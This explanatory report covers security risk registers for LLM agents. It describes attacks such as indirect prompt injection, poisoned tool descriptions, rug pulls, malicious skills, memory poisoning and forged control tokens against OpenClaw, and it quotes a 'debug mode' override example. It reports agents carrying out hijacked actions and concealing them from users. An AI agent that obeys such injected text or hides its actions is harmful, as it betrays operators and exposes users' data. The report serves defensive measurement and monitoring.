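# Detection signals and residual risk for security controls on LLM agents

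## Agents, attacks, controls and the terms of risk

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model reads content and chooses an action, and the program around it carries the action out. Much of that content comes from strangers, and the actions have effects outside the conversation, so an outsider can attack an agent by writing text that it will read. Security teams that run agents often respond by keeping a risk register, a table that lists, for each known attack technique, a control to stop it, an estimate of the residual risk left over, and a monitored signal that should show when the control is failing. The terms technique, control, residual risk and signal each need a fixed definition before anyone can assign numbers to them.

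### The agent loop

A hypothetical accounts agent reads mail from outside the company, queries the company's ledger and sends mail. A supplier writes to ask whether the company has paid an invoice. The client, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the text of the supplier's mail. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, in this case a ledger query with the invoice number. The client runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then returns a call to the mail tool, and the client sends the supplier a reply. The sent reply is the effect, and correcting the model's text afterwards cannot recall it.

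*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into eight stages, from the user's first prompt to the delivered response. In the middle stages, the client sends the prompt, the model draws on stored documents or memory and plans a tool call, and the client runs the call. These stages can repeat many times within one task, and each pass can bring new outside text into the prompt. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Under MCP, an agent requests a list of tools from a server and then calls them.

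Most agents also keep some memory. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. A note that the invented accounts agent saves in March can therefore enter a prompt in June, when no one remembers which email it came from. The guide also notes that agents often work outside any user's session, under machine accounts that may lack the oversight a logged-in person gets.

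### One stream for instructions and data

A language model receives its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text encoded as numbers, and uses it to compute which token is likely to come next. The operator's rules and a supplier's email are both part of that sequence. Developers mark the boundaries between them with special tokens and train the model to give the operator's text precedence. Training makes the model more likely to do so, but no code enforces it.

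An LLM receives instructions and data through the same input. As a result, models "cannot natively distinguish between data and instructions", according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026). Databases can avoid this problem with parameterised queries, in which the programmer sends the command and the values separately. The database then treats a customer's name as a name even if it contains a command.

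Attackers can also forge the boundary markers. The security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated this against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works across a user's own systems (MITRE, 2026). A malicious web page imitated OpenClaw's control tokens, and the model called an unrestricted execution tool. A script then planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, so that the attacker could keep issuing commands from a remote server. Zhang and colleagues note that models tend to follow text near the end of the prompt, where a client may well append a tool's output.

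Training and filtering can lower the share of injected instructions that a model follows, but the size of the reduction has to be measured, and nothing in the architecture brings that share to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that operators should expect such failures during normal operation and monitor for them, as companies already do with attacks on their laptops and servers.

### The families of attack

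In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types the hostile instruction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a financial agent that it is now in debug mode and should print the last ten card numbers it processed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which usually means inducing a model to break its safety policies. An injection may request an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that is a problem only because of who requested it.

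Indirect prompt injection places an instruction in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. Zhang and colleagues describe an email search that returns a message claiming that the search failed and that the agent should delete a project folder to clear the cache. If the agent attempts the deletion, the injection has become a hijack, even if a later control stops the call.

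Tool descriptions are also part of the prompt, and whoever writes a description can hide instructions in it. A poisoned description reaches the model in every session that lists the tool, including sessions that never call it.

A tool can also become malicious after a reviewer approves it, if its owner changes its description or the code behind it. Practitioners call this a rug pull. Careful review before approval can catch a poisoned description, but it can't catch a later change unless someone compares the running version with the approved one.

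Malicious extensions are packages, such as plug-ins or "skills", that add an ability to the agent but also carry hostile code or instructions. In January 2026 security researchers demonstrated one for OpenClaw, in which a prompt hidden in a shared skill led to arbitrary code execution on the user's machine. MITRE reports that the researchers also exploited weaknesses in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and that it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. A download count is therefore poor evidence that an extension is safe. OpenClaw's skills ran with the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its memory.

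An attacker poisons memory by getting a false fact or a hostile instruction into what the agent stores. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) distinguishes this persistent attack from transient injection, which affects only a single context. The difference matters to defenders because deleting a malicious email does not delete the memory it created. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule, that chartered flights are free, until a travel-booking agent stores it in memory. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date.

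An attacker can abuse an agent's permissions by getting it to use rights that the attacker lacks, without stealing a password. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. OWASP gives the example of an agent with broad database access that runs a query its requester could not have run. Each call looks authorised because the agent is allowed to make it. Agents can also combine permitted calls into a forbidden result, for instance by fetching sensitive records with one tool and placing them in a reply that an outsider can read. The danger grows when an agent has more access than its task requires. A speaker at the OpenSSF event described an agent that might pull the records of a whole family plan to process a single claim.

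Attackers who steal data through an agent usually use the agent's own tools, such as mail, messaging or file access. MITRE labels this technique "realized", meaning attackers have used it in the wild, while it labels most of the other OpenClaw techniques only "demonstrated".

Runaway cost attacks make an agent waste computing time or paid services. Zhang and colleagues list oversized requests, endless loops and excessive tool calls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such attacks, in which the service may stay up while costs rise, "denial-of-wallet". The wider category of unbounded consumption ranks sixth and prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, reproduced in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

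These families overlap because some describe ways into the agent (injection, tampered tools and poisoned memory) and others describe what the attacker does once inside (abused permissions, data theft and runaway cost). Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as exclusive categories, because a single attack can arrive in a poisoned document, hide behind unusual Unicode characters, leak the system prompt and then invoke a tool with too many privileges. A team that lists each name separately and adds up the losses will count one theft several times.

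### Catalogues of techniques

Most teams base their list of attack techniques on existing ones. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, modelled on its older ATT&CK framework for conventional networks. The OWASP threat guide already mentioned lists 17 numbered threats, each with mitigations. OWASP (2025) also released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, with input from over 100 contributors. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives its first entry as "Agent Goal Hijack". OpenSSF hosts SAFE-MCP (now also called SAF-MCP), a catalogue of over 80 techniques against models that use tools, which lists the rug pull as SAFE-T1201.

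The identifiers let two teams confirm that they mean the same attack. The catalogues increasingly refer to one another. For example, OWASP (2026) expanded the mappings from its list for language-model applications to both ATLAS and the agentic Top 10. The catalogues also change quickly. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that a single project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, so a register that cites an identifier should also record the catalogue's version.

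A company can't learn from any catalogue how often it will encounter a particular technique or how often its own control will fail. MITRE comes closest by using an attack's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but "demonstrated" means only that someone has made the attack work at least once, not that it happens with any particular frequency.

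### Controls and the risk they leave

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort defences into preventive, detective, corrective and compensating controls, and the first three names carry most of the weight in practice. A preventive control stops the attack before it has an effect. For the invented accounts agent this might be a policy enforcement point, meaning code outside the model that allows, holds or blocks each tool call, with a rule against mailing ledger data to unknown addresses. A detective control notices an attack during or after the event, as when a nightly job compares the mail the agent sent with the requests it had received. Corrective controls limit or repair the damage: someone revokes the agent's credentials, or restores its memory from an earlier copy. (A compensating control stands in for one that the team cannot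 use, for example a human approver where no automatic rule will do.)

One product may do several of these jobs, and it can fail at one while still doing the others well. For example, a mail gateway might keep blocking known bad addresses for weeks after its alerts have stopped reaching anyone.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "risk" to mean a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. Inherent risk is the expected frequency and size of loss without controls. Residual risk is what remains of this with controls in place, and it is the part the company bears.

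Inherent risk is harder to measure than residual risk because no deployed agent runs without controls. The model's own training to resist injection already counts as one. A team that reports a large fall from inherent to residual risk should therefore say which protections it removed, on paper or in a test, to get the higher figure. Residual risk describes a system that exists, but it changes as attackers revise their methods, suppliers change their tools and sensors stop working. An estimate in the risk register can therefore be wrong within a few months.

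### Three kinds of signal

A team learns through monitoring that an estimate is out of date. Dashboards tend to combine three things that are useful to separate. The names used for them below are this report's shorthand, not standard terms.

An attack signal is an observation that someone is attempting an attack, whether or not it works. If the invented accounts agent has a filter on incoming mail, each message the filter blocks is an attack signal. The number of blocked messages may rise because there are more attackers, or only because an engineer made the filter stricter. Either way, the count does not show how many hostile messages got through.

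A failure signal is an observation that an attack got past a control, and it has to come from a source other than that control. When the filter misclassifies a hostile mail, it records the mail as harmless, so the filter's own log won't reveal the miss. The mail server's records might reveal it by showing an outgoing message, with ledger data attached, to a recipient whom no legitimate request explains.

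A health signal is an observation that a control or sensor is running and receiving the data it needs. A simple health signal for the filter compares the number of messages it scanned with the number the mail server delivered to the agent. If the server delivered 400 and the filter scanned 250, 150 messages reached the agent unexamined, and the filter's low count of attacks for that day is weak evidence that few attacks arrived.

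Health signals matter most when there are no failure signals. A month without failure signals is some evidence of low residual risk, but only if the sensors were working and there were attacks to catch. If a log feed broke in the first week, the absence of failure signals that month is not evidence of low risk.

### The accounts agent in numbers

The invented accounts agent runs 1,000 sessions a day, where a session is one task from the incoming mail to the final effect. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker against one target. The agent faces 12 campaigns a year, each with 15 attempts, one per session. These figures are made up and stay fixed so that later calculations can build on one another.

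Twelve campaigns of 15 attempts each make 180 hostile sessions a year. If the agent runs every day, it handles 365,000 sessions a year, so about one in 2,000 (0.05%) is hostile. Any alarm must therefore detect very few attacks among a very large volume of ordinary supplier mail. The attacker may need only one of the 15 attempts to work, so the failure rate per attempt differs from the failure rate per campaign, and a failure rate is nearly useless unless it is labelled as one or the other.

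The number of campaigns is also known for the invented company, whereas a real team sees only the attempts that some signal caught and has to estimate the rest.

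## What one row of the risk register must contain

Each row of the risk register links one attack technique to one control and needs eight fields: the technique; the path it takes and the component it affects; the control and the assumption behind it; the way the control fails; the residual risk, with its evidence and date; the failure signal and its data source; the owner; and the threshold at which someone acts. Public examples tend to give less detail in the later fields.

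OpenClaw, the open-source agent that HiddenLayer attacked, has one of the more detailed public examples. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the project's community maintains, catalogues 22 threats by ATLAS tactic. A separate page for each tactic then gives every threat a table of attributes. Two entries from OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, slightly condensed, look like this:

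| Field | Indirect prompt injection (T-EXEC-002) | Approval bypass (T-EXEC-004) |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS ID | AML.T0051.001 | AML.T0043 |
| Description | Malicious instructions in content the agent fetches | Commands crafted to get past the approval allowlist |
| Attack vector | Malicious URLs, poisoned emails, compromised webhooks | Obfuscated commands, aliases, manipulated file paths |
| Affected components | Web fetching, email intake, external data sources | The approval code and the command allowlist |
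| Current mitigations | Random boundary markers around outside content, normalisation of lookalike characters, a security notice, the model's own robustness | An allowlist, a question to the user, normalisation of commands |
| Residual risk | Depends on the model; the wrapper is "soft guidance an adaptive attacker can erode" | High; "normalization narrows but does not eliminate obfuscation bypass" |
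| Recommendations | Separate execution contexts for wrapped content | Wider normalisation to cover new obfuscation |

The format has no fields for a detection signal, an owner or a date. An operator can learn from the second entry that a disguised command may get past the allowlist, but not what would appear in the records if one did.

### Technique, path and component

A catalogue identifier is a good start for the first field, but it is too coarse to define a row. OpenClaw maps its 22 threats to only nine ATLAS identifiers. One of them, AML.T0043 ("Craft Adversarial Data"), covers both a shell command disguised to pass the allowlist and a malicious skill disguised to pass the marketplace's moderation. These attacks arrive by different routes and are subject to different controls, so each needs its own row and signal.

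GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, helped develop a stricter format for naming a risk. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets it out as part of the Agentic Risk and Capability framework. Every risk in the register must originate in an element of the system, follow one of three failure modes (agent failure, external manipulation, or the malfunction of a tool or resource) and lead to at least one hazard. For example, prompt injection through malicious websites counts as external manipulation of the agent's ability to search the internet. Because the element can be a capability like this one instead of a named tool, the entry stays valid when a developer swaps one search service for another. However, the entry gives little detail about the route an attack takes after the agent has read the page.

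The route matters because the control and the signal are often at different points along it. OpenClaw's threat model outlines three routes as attack chains. In one, an attacker poisons a web page, and the agent fetches the page, follows its instructions and sends data to the attacker's server. In another, an injected prompt leads to an approval bypass and then to command execution. If the path field records only the first step, nobody filling in the later fields will think to look for evidence at the last one.

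### The control, its assumption and how it fails

Every control depends on some condition, and its row should state that condition so that someone can check it. OpenClaw rates the effectiveness of the controls on its skill marketplace, and it rates VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, "High when enabled". The scan runs only if the operator has supplied an API key. The rating therefore combines a judgement about the scanner with an assumption about the configuration. A script can check the configuration every hour, so the row can list that check as a health signal.

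Other assumptions concern people or the model. In tool argument injection, an attacker uses the prompt to change the values that the agent passes to a tool. OpenClaw's entry for this attack lists the residual risk as high because the defence "relies on user judgment". The control is an approval request, which depends on the user reading the command before clicking "approve". Content wrapping depends on the model treating everything between two markers as data, but nothing enforces this.

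The way a control fails usually follows from its assumption. The approval check compares a command with a list, but a shell can unpack aliases, wrappers and chained commands before it runs anything. OpenClaw's normalisation code tries to unpack them first. If it interprets a command differently from the shell, a forbidden command can pass as a permitted one. A row that describes this failure also suggests looking for it in a record of what the operating system ran, rather than what the approval code read.

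A team also has to establish that the control exists. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, which draws on an OWASP guide to multi-agent systems, devotes one of its ten phases to comparing planned controls with the source code. If the team has no access to the code, as with a vendor's closed product, it must count every control as planned rather than implemented, unless the vendor's attestation or an outside audit shows otherwise. Without this rule, the team could lower its risk estimate based on marketing claims alone.

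### Residual risk, with its evidence and date

The most specific evidence on residual risk in OpenClaw's threat model is in its entry for direct prompt injection. The entry cites a 2026 crowdsourced attack contest in which the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal, was 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reports an ASR above 80% against state-of-the-art defences for adaptive attackers, who know the defence and revise their attacks against it. The ASR in this one cell of the register therefore ranges from 0.5% to over 80%, depending on the model and the attacker.

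The 0.5% also depends on the scoring rule. The contest counted an attack only if the agent both carried it out and concealed it, so the figure excludes attacks that moved the data but left a visible trace. A company that can lose data either way would want the higher figure that includes both. The evidence part of the field should therefore give the model, the kind of attacker, the unit and the definition of success. If the operator changes the model, the figure no longer applies to the system.

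OpenClaw also ranks 13 of its 22 threats by likelihood and impact. Direct injection has high likelihood and critical impact, which makes it a critical risk. Indirect injection, with high likelihood and high impact, is ranked as a high risk, and so is approval bypass, with medium likelihood and high impact. The matrix is not quite consistent. Credential theft and command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet OpenClaw ranks the first as critical and the second as high. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the matrix does not include it. The matrix also omits tool argument injection, even though that threat's own entry rates the residual risk as high.

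Khoo and colleagues score impact and likelihood on five-point scales and let each organisation set a minimum score for both. In their example of a hypothetical research agent, 38 risks apply. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these require 17 controls. In their second example, a coding agent starts with 48 risks and 25 remain, partly because its company sets a lower threshold. Organisations use these scores to decide which risks need controls, so a register also needs a second estimate of the risk that remains once the controls are running.

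The framework gives less guidance on that second estimate. Khoo and colleagues call residual risks "intrinsically difficult" to identify and name two common sources. Guardrails trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and two capabilities can combine to create a risk that neither has alone. These are reasons to distrust a low estimate, but they don't explain how to estimate the risk.

Under MAESTRO, the team starts from a threat's severity and likelihood, considers how effective the controls are and whether anyone has implemented them, and rates the remaining risk from low to critical. A threat with no controls keeps its full inherent risk. The team then marks the remaining risk as mitigated, accepted, transferred (to an insurer, say) or deferred. The order of the steps is sensible, but MAESTRO has no rule for how far a control of "medium" effectiveness should lower the level, so two careful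 teams could assign different levels from the same facts. Recording the evidence beside the level at least lets them see why their ratings differ.

### The failure signal and where it comes from

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on what OpenClaw leaves out. Their scheme covers 14 threat categories, including prompt injection, data leakage, model theft, model drift and misinformation. For each category, it lists the attack vectors, the "monitoring artifacts" that might reveal each vector, and a logging pipeline that collects these artifacts at particular stages of the agent's work. For instructions hidden in a tool's output, the artifacts include unexpected fields and imperative language where there should be data. For memory tampering, they include a log of every write.

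The scheme gives an operator many things to watch but doesn't estimate residual risk. The operator therefore can't use it to decide which of several dozen artifacts deserve an analyst's time, or how reassuring it is when one shows no sign of attack. OpenClaw's threat model has the opposite gap, so a team could reasonably combine the two, category by category.

SAFE-MCP, the OpenSSF catalogue of attacks on tool-using models, is meant to keep the defensive material in one place. OpenSSF's *Securing Agentic AI in Practice* (2026) describes the catalogue's goal as standardising how people name, detect and mitigate attacks, and mentions mappings to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. According to SourcePulse's *safe-mcp by SAFE-MCP*, a third-party project listing, each of the 81 techniques comes with mitigation strategies and detection rules. *Securing the Tool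 Layer* derives its threat taxonomy from SAFE-MCP and describes software that checks tool calls and responses as they happen.

A technique page opens with the tactic, identifier, severity and date of first observation. ITU's *SAFE-T1201*, the page for the rug pull, rates the severity as high and credits the discovery to the security firm Invariant Labs in April 2025. The page also says it was last updated on 15 January 2025, about three months before that discovery, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. The error is small, but a team that copies a detection rule into its own register should record when it copied and tested the rule rather than rely on the page's dates.

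We still need to establish which observations can count as a failure signal. A control cannot report its own misses. For example, a content filter logs each malicious email it misses as ordinary mail.

A little algebra makes the problem plain. Suppose A hostile and N ordinary messages arrive in a month. The filter catches a share r of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks a share f of the ordinary ones. Then:

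- messages blocked = rA + fN
- hostile messages passed = (1 − r)A

The filter's log gives the total for the first line. The second line requires A and r separately, and they can't be calculated from the total alone.

Suppose the invented accounts agent faces one campaign of 15 attempts in March, and the filter blocks 12 of them, so 3 reach the model. In April there are two campaigns with better-written messages, and the filter blocks 12 of 30 attempts. Ignoring false alarms, the dashboard shows 12 blocks in both months, although the number of hostile messages reaching the model has risen from 3 to 18. If the April messages had been as clumsy as those in March, the filter would have blocked 24, and the higher count would have looked alarming even though only 6 messages would have reached the model.

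Evidence of the filter's misses has to come from later in the path. If the model follows one of those messages and tries to mail ledger data to an unknown address, the policy enforcement point may stop it. That block is an attack signal for the enforcement point and a failure signal for the filter, because the hostile text must have passed the filter to produce the call. In the same way, each control in a series can supply failure signals for the ones before it. Only the effects themselves can reveal what the last control missed, which is why the mail server's record of what left the company is so valuable.

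A signal kept in a separate log file is not necessarily independent of the control. A second classifier that reads the same mail and was trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same messages. Several artifacts in Zhang and colleagues' scheme have this weakness when the control is a content filter. Searching the prompt for suspicious phrases is a useful check on a system without such a filter, but much less useful for checking a filter that searches for the same phrases. A log of writes to memory is better because it records what happened, regardless of the wording that caused it.

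The source of the record also matters. OpenSSF recommends logging the model's decision and the executed call as separate events. The executed call is stronger evidence for a failure signal, because a hijacked model can give a misleading account of its plan, while the mail server records the message that was sent. The agent's credentials should not allow it to edit the server's record.

Rescanning last month's mail with this month's filter rules is a partial exception. It is worth doing because it can find messages that the old rules missed, and in that limited sense the new rules act as a separate source. But the rescan can find only what the new rules recognise, so an attack that evades both versions stays undetected.

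MAESTRO comes close to the independence rule but doesn't state it. It requires at least one preventive and one detective control for every threat of high or critical severity, and it flags any threat with only one control as having a single point of failure. A team could still technically meet the two-control requirement by listing the filter as the preventive control and an alert on the filter's block count as the detective one. Adding the data source to the row makes this easy to spot.

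### The owner and the value that triggers action

In MAESTRO, every accepted or deferred risk has a named owner, and the owners should include someone from the business as well as technical staff. When a signal fires, an analyst can see that the agent has emailed a ledger extract to a stranger, but switching off the agent's email may leave hundreds of suppliers without an answer, and someone must have the authority to accept that. The row can name both the person who receives the alert and the person who decides what to do.

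MAESTRO also schedules monthly reviews for critical residual risks, quarterly for high, twice a year for medium and once a year for low, with an immediate review whenever the threat landscape changes. However, its residual risk register has no column for a monitored signal. Unless someone notices a change, a control that breaks the day after a review can stay broken for most of a month for a critical risk, or most of a quarter for a high one, while the register still shows the old risk level.

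A trigger value closes some of that gap if it comes with a specific action, such as "suspend the mail tool after one confirmed message." An instruction like "investigate unusual activity" is too vague to prompt an urgent response. Health signals need their own trigger value because the right response to a broken sensor is to repair it and review the period it missed, rather than look for an attacker.

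### A complete row for the accounts agent

The invented accounts agent's row for indirect injection through the incoming mail could look like this (every entry is made up apart from the ATLAS identifier):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001, in ATLAS as of 1 October 2026 |
| Path and component | Supplier's mail, prompt, ledger query, outgoing mail; affects the mail reader, the model and the mail tool |
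| Control and assumption | Filter on incoming mail; assumes that it scans every message and attachment in the form the model will read |
| How it fails | The attacker rewords the instruction or hides it in a file type the filter skips, or the mail bypasses the filter |
| Residual risk | Up to 12 successful campaigns a year, each exposing the ledger records the agent can query. Evidence: assumed number of campaigns; no test of the filter yet. Date: 1 October 2026 |
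| Failure signal and source | Ledger data in outgoing mail to a recipient whom no legitimate request explains; from the mail server's sent records, the ledger's query log and the list of supplier contacts |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; the security analyst on duty receives the alert |
| Trigger and action | One confirmed message: suspend the mail tool and revise the estimate. Any day on which the filter scans fewer messages than the server delivers: repair the feed and examine the unscanned mail |

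The residual risk entry is 12, the full number of campaigns the agent faces in a year, because the filter gets no credit until someone tests it. This is a stricter version of MAESTRO's treatment of unverified controls. The true figure is almost certainly lower, since the model will resist some injections by itself. But the owner can see exactly what the 12 is based on and what kind of evidence would lower it, which a cell marked "medium" would not show.

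The filter supplies none of the three data sources for the failure signal, and its scan count is used only in the health check. The policy enforcement point needs its own row. Its blocked calls cannot serve as the failure signal in that row, but they would make a good second signal in the filter's row.

### Techniques that nobody has listed

One objection to a register built from known techniques is that it will always be out of date. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This is a good way to exclude speculation, but it also excludes any attack too new for anyone to have written up. Thresholds remove more risks, and the 28 they remove from the research-agent example may never receive a control, let alone a detection signal.

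The best reply is to tie failure signals to effects. The signal in the invented row would fire whenever ledger data left by mail for an unexplained recipient, whether the instruction came from a poisoned memory, a tool description that changed overnight or a technique that no catalogue yet includes. The list of harmful effects is also shorter than the list of techniques. It changes mainly when the company gives the agent a new tool, which the company can control more easily than what attackers invent. A register can therefore include a few rows with "any" in the technique field and a harmful effect in the path field.

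The reply holds better for some effects than for others. The signal depends on the company recording the channel the agent uses, and a hijacked agent that can run code and open its own network connection may bypass the mail server. The signal also fires after the mail has gone, when the company can only limit the consequences.

More seriously, some harmful effects look like ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical agent whose long-term memory an attacker has seeded with a false patient record. When a clinician later asks for a dosage, the agent reasons sensibly from the record to a dangerous answer. The request and the recipient are legitimate, and every tool call may be within the rules. An effect-based signal would have to rely on an independent source for the right dose, which is roughly what the clinician was asking for. To detect such attacks, the defender has to monitor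 the entry point, in this case writes to memory, and that requires someone to have already thought of the technique.

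## Measuring how often a control fails under attack

The mail filter in the hypothetical accounts agent doesn't count as reducing risk in the risk register until someone tests it. The obvious test is to send the agent the same hostile messages with the filter off and then on, and count how many succeed. Suppose 40 of 200 messages succeed without the filter and 10 succeed with it. The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 20% to 5%. The ASR measures the whole agent, including any resistance the model has by itself. The filter's own failure rate is 25%, because 10 of the 40 messages that would have succeeded without it still do.

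Published ASRs for a single model can differ by a factor of 70, depending on what the testers counted, who attacked, how many tries the attackers had and how success was judged. This makes it risky for a team without time for its own test to borrow a published rate.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The attack success rates in OpenClaw's threat model, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, with support from AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every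 model, least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each scenario began partway through a harmless conversation. In one, a user had asked an agent to check for urgent mail, and the participant controlled the text of one marketing email in the inbox. To win, the participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent had one turn to respond but could make several tool calls during it.

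Two judges scored the result. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the forbidden action, and a language model rated the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, meaning that the reply gave no hint of the attack. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion, a threshold the organisers took from earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. An attack had to satisfy both judges in 32 of the 41 scenarios, only the program in seven, and only the language model in two.

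Requiring attacks to be concealed greatly lowers the measured success rates. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the attempts that produced the harmful action also passed the second judge, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that roughly 2% of attempts produced the action.

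Someone who read only the agent's replies would have had no warning of about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions, or about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's. The participants were trying to hide their attacks, so a careless attacker might leave more traces. Still, a register row has a weak failure signal if it relies on staff noticing an odd reply.

A judge that reads only the agent's reply can also record a successful attack as a failure. In the tests reported in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in the reply. Chen and colleagues avoided this error by checking the state of the simulated systems, for instance whether an unauthorised payment had gone through.

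### Attempts, scenarios and selected attacks

The Arena's organisers divided successes by all attempts, including those that participants abandoned after seeing the reply, which gives 3.2% across all models. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and dividing by that number instead gives 12.8%. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, about a similar competition in 2025, contains the same kind of discrepancy. It reports more than 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks, or about 3.4%, but also an average success rate of 12.7%, which must use a different denominator.

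The gap grows when the unit changes from the attempt to the scenario. The Arena's results for its most and least robust models look like this (the 2% is calculated from the published shares):

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the harmful action, concealed or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Attempts that passed all the judges | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% | 100% |
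| Reruns of attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

The per-attempt rate is the right measure for a single hostile email. If an attacker can keep sending them, the share of scenarios that someone eventually broke is more relevant. By that measure, the most robust model in the competition failed in 13 of 37 scenarios (the reported results leave out four scenarios from an early round).

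The reruns had much higher success rates because they used 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. Rerunning known attacks is a reasonable way to check a new version of an agent, but the result depends heavily on which attacks are used. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A team that tests its agent only with attacks collected from a weak model will therefore underestimate how often attacks can succeed.

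Running an attack only once is also unreliable. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues tested each attack only once per model during the competition because there were so many, and they list this as a limitation. A company with a few hundred test emails can run each one several times.

### Surface, safeguards and the attacker's knowledge

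Participants in the Arena succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% on coding agents. The order varies by model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used transcripts from real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, part of the difference comes from how the organisers built the scenarios.

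The software around the model also matters. Chen and colleagues tested whole agents in simulated copies of over 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal. The most robust, Claude Code, had an ASR of over 25%. Agents built with Google's kit reached 55.7% when a third party planted the attack, and OpenClaw on DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 59.6% when the user was the attacker. These rates are far above the Arena's mainly because an automated attacker had refined each attack in advance, while the Arena's totals include every attack idea that failed.

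Chen and colleagues also found that hostile skills and tool descriptions worked more often than hostile content in the environment, such as a message in an inbox. Agents were more vulnerable in mail, chat and calendar services than in payment and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious injections. The hypothetical accounts agent handles financial data but receives its instructions by mail, so an attack success rate measured on a payment site would probably underestimate its vulnerability.

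Safeguards can lower the rate. The Arena's organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models, and they ran most of the models without the extended reasoning that many products use. The 0.5% therefore describes a model without its usual filters. A company that runs the same model behind a filter might see a lower failure rate, but it has to measure the difference.

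Participants in the Arena also saw the entire conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. A stranger who writes to a company's accounts address usually knows neither of these things. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the frequency of successful attacks in the real world. The bound does not cover longer attacks, because the competition did not let participants read the agent's reply and send a better second email, as a real attacker can.

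### Rates for newer models

The Arena's models were at least a generation old by the end of 2026. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 model releases. It also lists results from the company's ongoing public competitions. In the November competition, participants succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, the lowest and highest rates among 24 models. These competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the rates don't measure prompt injection alone.

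The tracker has a separate injection benchmark that allows the attacker 15 attacks. The news site iAfrica reports break rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron's break rate is 11.4% in one Gray Swan test and 94.3% in another, but the two tests use different attacks and allow different numbers of tries.

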